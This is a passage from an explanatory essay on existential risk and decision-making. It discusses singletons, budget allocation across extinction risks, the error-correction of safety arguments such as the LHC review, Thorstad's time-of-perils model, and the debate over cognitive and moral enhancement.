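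If the risk of extinction is instead 0.1% a year, as in some of the growth models, waiting 1,000 years means a 63% chance of extinction. At that rate, people should wait no more than about ten years for the same improvement. Goetz expects the real risk to be much higher than three in a million per century, which weakens his case for waiting thousands of years.

A singleton would also remove the protection of having several independent judges. A single ruler is like the one chosen person in the table, who approves 10% of harmful projects, while a majority of five approves only 0.9%. A world government that decided by vote could keep some of this protection if its members were free to disagree.

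Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) questions whether a singleton is possible. It argues that there is no evidence that a powerful agent could make itself fully unified and rational, and that a large body of mathematical theory rules this out in many circumstances. Groups can certainly have inconsistent preferences even if their members do not. If one third of voters rank three policies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

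This is a good reason to doubt that a world government would behave like the planner in the growth models. Such a government might still be able to prevent races or ban a weapon, since existing governments enforce laws despite their inconsistencies.

Countries can also get some of the benefits of a singleton by giving up control over one danger at a time. The Montreal Protocol limited the production of certain chemicals and left its members independent in almost everything else. If such a narrow treaty turns out to be a mistake, its members can change it or leave. But this approach works only for dangers people have identified and can monitor, and a small laboratory is much harder to find than a chemical factory.

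## Whether better judgement and greater intelligence lower the risk

The agents in most of these models know the odds and calculate correctly, while real people often do neither. Better judgement would help people who want to survive and have a fixed amount of money to spend. But accurate beliefs can also weaken the motive to prevent extinction, and greater intelligence can create new dangers.

### Dividing money among several risks

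Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, one of 50% and one of 10%. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Cutting the 50% risk by one percentage point raises this to 0.51 × 0.9, or 45.9%. Cutting the 10% risk by one point raises it only to 0.5 × 0.91, or 45.5%. Cutting the larger risk helps more because avoiding one disaster does no good if the other happens, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the smaller risk but only a 50% chance of surviving the larger one.

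Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people take this into account. Participants imagined that they ran an organisation with $100 million to divide among projects to prevent three independent disasters. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the full $100 million would reduce its probability. They had to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

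The best way to split the budget depends on a ratio for each disaster, which is the chance of surviving it divided by the amount that the full budget would add to that chance. The money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the two disasters should share the remaining money equally. The following example uses invented numbers.

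| Disaster | Chance of surviving it now | Increase if it gets the full $100 million | Ratio | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40 points | 0.75 | $75 million |
| B | 50% | 40 points | 1.25 | $25 million |
| C | 80% | 10 points | 8 | $0 |

The best allocation raises the chance of surviving all three disasters from 12% to 28.8%, while an equal split raises it only to 22.9%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point costs the same for A as for B, but the best allocation gives A three times as much money because humanity is less likely to survive it.

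In the first experiment, 783 Americans each solved six problems, from a set of 120, about dividing money among three projects. They spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 if one project gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of the difference may come from averaging the choices of people who favoured different projects, which makes those choices look more even than they were.

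Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model to participants' answers. In that model, participants weighted how much good the money would do at about 80% of what the best allocations required, but weighted the chance of survival at only about 27% of what they required.

Another 1,289 people solved the same problems with the information presented differently. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of it happening. The other group also saw how many times the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is enough to rank the projects. Neither change helped, as the correlation between people's allocations and the best ones was 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment. Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should instead choose between complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall chance of survival.

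The participants were members of the public spending imaginary money, and policymakers might do better. The error also matters much less when the risks are small. If the two risks were 1% and 0.1% instead of 50% and 10%, a cut in the larger would lower the combined risk by 0.999 times the size of the cut, and a cut in the smaller by 0.99 times. People could then buy the cheapest reductions. Real projects also usually have diminishing returns, which is a good reason to spread money more evenly than in the experiment.

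### When the safety analysis may be wrong

People also have to estimate the risks, which is especially hard when they are very small. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, CERN asked a group of physicists to review its safety. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compared its collisions with those of cosmic rays, particles from space that often strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. They estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and 10³¹ times in the visible universe. They concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat from the collider.

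Goetz's figure of 1 in 10³¹ for the risk seems to come from the count for the universe, which is not a probability. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, put the probability at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

A figure like that, like the Trinity calculation, is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

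P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possible flaw, so the total would be practically the same if the report had put the risk at 1 in 10⁴⁰.

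Serious flaws in scientific work are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some mistakes are slips. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Others come from incomplete science. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay helps to keep it warm.

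Long arguments give more opportunities for error. The analysis that put an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of a catastrophe at the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, or 150,000 times that limit.

The analysis did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the gap had not hidden a known danger. But the gap shows that a panel of experts can overlook something important.

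Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, the chance of it killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overconfident to assume the chance was that low without further argument.

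That last probability is the weakest part of their case, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows how to estimate it. As with Trinity, most flaws in the argument would not mean that the machine was dangerous. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, the collider would have to make one, which is impossible under standard general relativity. The black hole would also have to grow quickly and be stable, although physicists expect it to evaporate almost at once. One could reasonably put the chance of all this well below 0.15%, even without trusting the review.

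Independent arguments are the best protection against error. There are several arguments against dangerous black holes. The first is that black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they somehow lost their charge, cosmic rays should have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers can still see these stars. If each of three arguments had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. Arguments that share an assumption give less protection.

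Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They say that nobody knows of a way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but even someone who thinks it is 90% likely to be flawed should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

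Allowing for error makes people more cautious about projects with tiny reported risks. Suppose an agent will accept a risk of at most one in 10 million. The agent would go ahead if it took a reported risk of one in a billion at face value, but would stop if correcting for a possible flaw in the report raised the risk to one in a million. If independent checks then reduced the chance of a flaw to one in 100,000, the risk would drop to about one in 90 million and the agent could proceed. Such an agent gambles less often on bad evidence without having to refuse every gamble.

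### When pessimism weakens the motive to act

In Growiec and Prettner's paradox of doom, described earlier, people who discover that extinction is more likely than they thought may try less hard to prevent it, because they have a shorter future to protect.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person discounts the future for both m, the yearly risk of individual death, and M, the yearly risk of extinction, while the head of a family discounts it only for M. They also consider the point of view of a gene, for which the discount falls in between. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so one birth does not fully make up for one death. The table shows how many years the future is worth after discounting, assuming that m is 1% and that a birth makes up for half a death.

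| Point of view | If M is 0.1% | If M is 0.2% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 91 years | 83 years | 8% |
| Gene | 166 years | 143 years | 14% |
| Family | 1,000 years | 500 years | 50% |

The bad news most discourages people who care about their descendants, because a selfish person expects to die soon anyway. But even then, those people have six times as much to protect as the selfish person, so caring about descendants still strengthens the motive to prevent extinction.

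The paradox is not a good argument for keeping people ignorant. In the model, people act on the risk they believe they face, and Growiec and Prettner think politicians currently behave as if that risk were about zero. Someone who believes that will pay nothing to reduce it. Learning the truth gives them a reason to act, even if that reason would be stronger at a somewhat lower risk.

Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that lower M itself, and this makes prevention much more attractive. If a treaty permanently cut M from 0.2% to 0.1%, the family's future would double from 500 years to 1,000, whereas removing a one-off 1% risk would add only five years. The exception does not make the more pessimistic family more eager for prevention than the other, however, because a family that started at 0.1% would gain 1,000 years if a treaty halved its risk.

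### Thorstad's result

Thorstad makes a related argument in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who give great weight to later generations also think extinction is quite likely this century, and it seems obvious that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. He starts with a simple model in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Survivors of this century can then expect a future worth

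v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

if this century is included. Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v

and r cancels. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50. Both are worth half a century. Nothing that affects only this century's risk can be worth more than one century, however long humanity might last if it were lucky.

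Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less the higher the risk is. A one-point cut is worth 0.05 centuries if the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries if it is 2%. The same is true of Growiec and Prettner's one-off 1% risk. How much a pessimist should spend therefore depends on whether a large risk is easier to reduce than a small one. It often will be, because a neglected danger is more likely to have cheap solutions nobody has tried.

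The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a "time of perils" lasting N centuries, after which the risk falls to a much lower level. If the risk is 20% a century until then, the value of a 10% reduction in this century's risk, measured in centuries, depends on N.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
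| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Preventing an existential catastrophe is worth most if the danger will soon pass and the future after that is very safe. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

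Pessimism can therefore strengthen the case for prevention, but only up to a point. Most of the value in the table is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is highest when r is 1/N. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth most when the risk is about 20% a century. Above that level, the cut is worth less because humanity is less likely to survive the remaining centuries.

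### Whether wisdom will end the danger

Better judgement is one thing that might end a time of perils. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect standards of reasoning to rise this century, and Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that such changes would be large enough. Suppose a country with 5% of the world's population joined a world union. The union would act for 20 times as many people, so by his reasoning it would care at most 20 times as much about preventing extinction. He thinks pessimists need a much larger change. Governments' patience is also unlikely to increase enough, because voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they were.

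These are good reasons to doubt that existing trends will make humanity safe. But how much people care about a risk is a poor guide to how far it will fall. In the growth simulation described earlier, replacing ten self-interested countries with a single planner meant that each decision took ten times as many people into account, and it raised the chance of surviving forever from about 10% to 65%. The outcome also depended on how well safety measures worked.

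### Making people more intelligent

Intelligence may be easier to increase than wisdom. *SMART POLICY* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities, such as attention, understanding and memory. Education and caffeine are familiar examples, and future methods might include much stronger drugs or brain implants.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous. Harris (2010), in *MORAL ENHANCEMENT AND FREEDOM*, quotes the steps of their argument:

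1. Causing great harm is much easier than producing an equally great benefit.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, gives small groups and even individuals the power to harm millions.
3. In a large population, some people will want to use that power unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals by enough to prevent this.
5. Faster scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse until someone can.

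Harris thinks the first step is plainly false. In 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa stopped a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board. This took him no longer than many killers have needed for their crimes. Vaccines have saved hundreds of millions of people from smallpox.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that opportunities to save many people are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but they can save the same number only if something else is already threatening those people. Eradicating smallpox took ten years and required vaccination in every country, whereas a few people with the virus could start an epidemic. A life also depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it.

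This asymmetry is greatest for extinction. Persson and Savulescu use "Ultimate Harm" to mean making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Stopping one attempt to do this does not make life safe forever, because another could come the next day.

The third step depends on how many people have the means to destroy the world. Suppose that one person in 100 million would do it if they could, and that anyone who tries succeeds unless there is a defence. The chance that somebody destroys the world is then as follows.

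| People with the means | No protection | Half as many people want to | Defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.00001% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 99.995% | 99.3% | 9.5% |

Once a billion people have the means to cause a catastrophe, halving the number who want to do so barely reduces the risk. This supports Persson and Savulescu's view that moral improvement would have to be extensive. Eliminating 99% of the malice would work as well as stopping 99% of the attempts, but no known treatment comes close to eliminating that much. Scientists at least know how to look for defences against particular weapons.

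Harris emphasises that cognitive enhancement could improve our defences. More capable scientists might develop vaccines against engineered diseases or ways to deflect asteroids, and improving human morals would not stop an asteroid. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's point that a "global village" will have its village idiots. Incompetent people could cause a disaster by accident, and cognitive enhancement might reduce their number. Meanwhile, people die every day that medical progress is delayed.

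Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed halting cognitive enhancement. They had called faster progress worse in one respect, not worse overall, and they want some of the research to go into improving people's morals. But they later speculated that technological progress has been for the worse overall since people gained the means to cause Ultimate Harm about half a century ago, as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly.

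Neither side shows which effect is larger. If enhancement sped up dangerous and protective discoveries equally, humanity would probably be safer, because it would spend less time exposed to asteroids and existing nuclear arsenals. Persson and Savulescu's argument holds only if the dangers arrive faster than the protection. That is plausible for biological weapons, because making a virus more deadly may be easier than vaccinating billions of people against it. It is less plausible for natural disasters, since greater intelligence does not make them more frequent.

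Slowing cognitive enhancement would also have drawbacks. Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* points out that the faster science Persson and Savulescu fear could also make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* builds on this by proposing that researchers working on moral enhancement get cognitive enhancement first. Once they had found a safe and effective way to improve people's morals, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement too.

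The proposal would keep powerful enhancements away from most people until moral enhancements were ready. But it would work only if every country enforced the rule. As in the technology races described earlier, a government that wanted better weapons scientists could gain an advantage by enhancing their intelligence but not their morals. The rule would also do nothing about people who are already intelligent enough to build such weapons.

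In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), Carter and Gordon question whether one can improve intelligence and morality separately. They argue that anyone who tries to improve a person's thinking must partly aim at moral goods too. Harris likewise thinks that much immorality rests on false beliefs. Racists usually believe false things about other groups, and education has done much to reduce racism.

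Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps but do not think it is enough. People often know what is right and still do something else, and it is hard to see how more knowledge would change that. They suspect that moral progress since the time of Confucius and Socrates has been small compared with technological progress. The experiments on cooperation described earlier partly fit both views, since more intelligent groups cooperated better in the long run but had less trust in people they knew to be less intelligent.

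Harris also objects that moral enhancement might take away people's freedom to do wrong, and says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. Persson and Savulescu reply that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as today's most moral people, who are no less free than anyone else. This answers the objection for people who choose enhancement, but Persson and Savulescu had argued in 2008 that it should be compulsory.

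Moral enhancement might not prevent the gambles Goetz describes, because the people who take them need not be malicious. As Goetz showed in replying to the altruist, someone who cares equally about everyone alive will still accept a 0.9% chance of extinction for a 1% gain in everyone's utility. They would refuse only if they also cared about something beyond the people now alive. Greater intelligence would help them estimate the odds, but also discover new gambles of the same kind.
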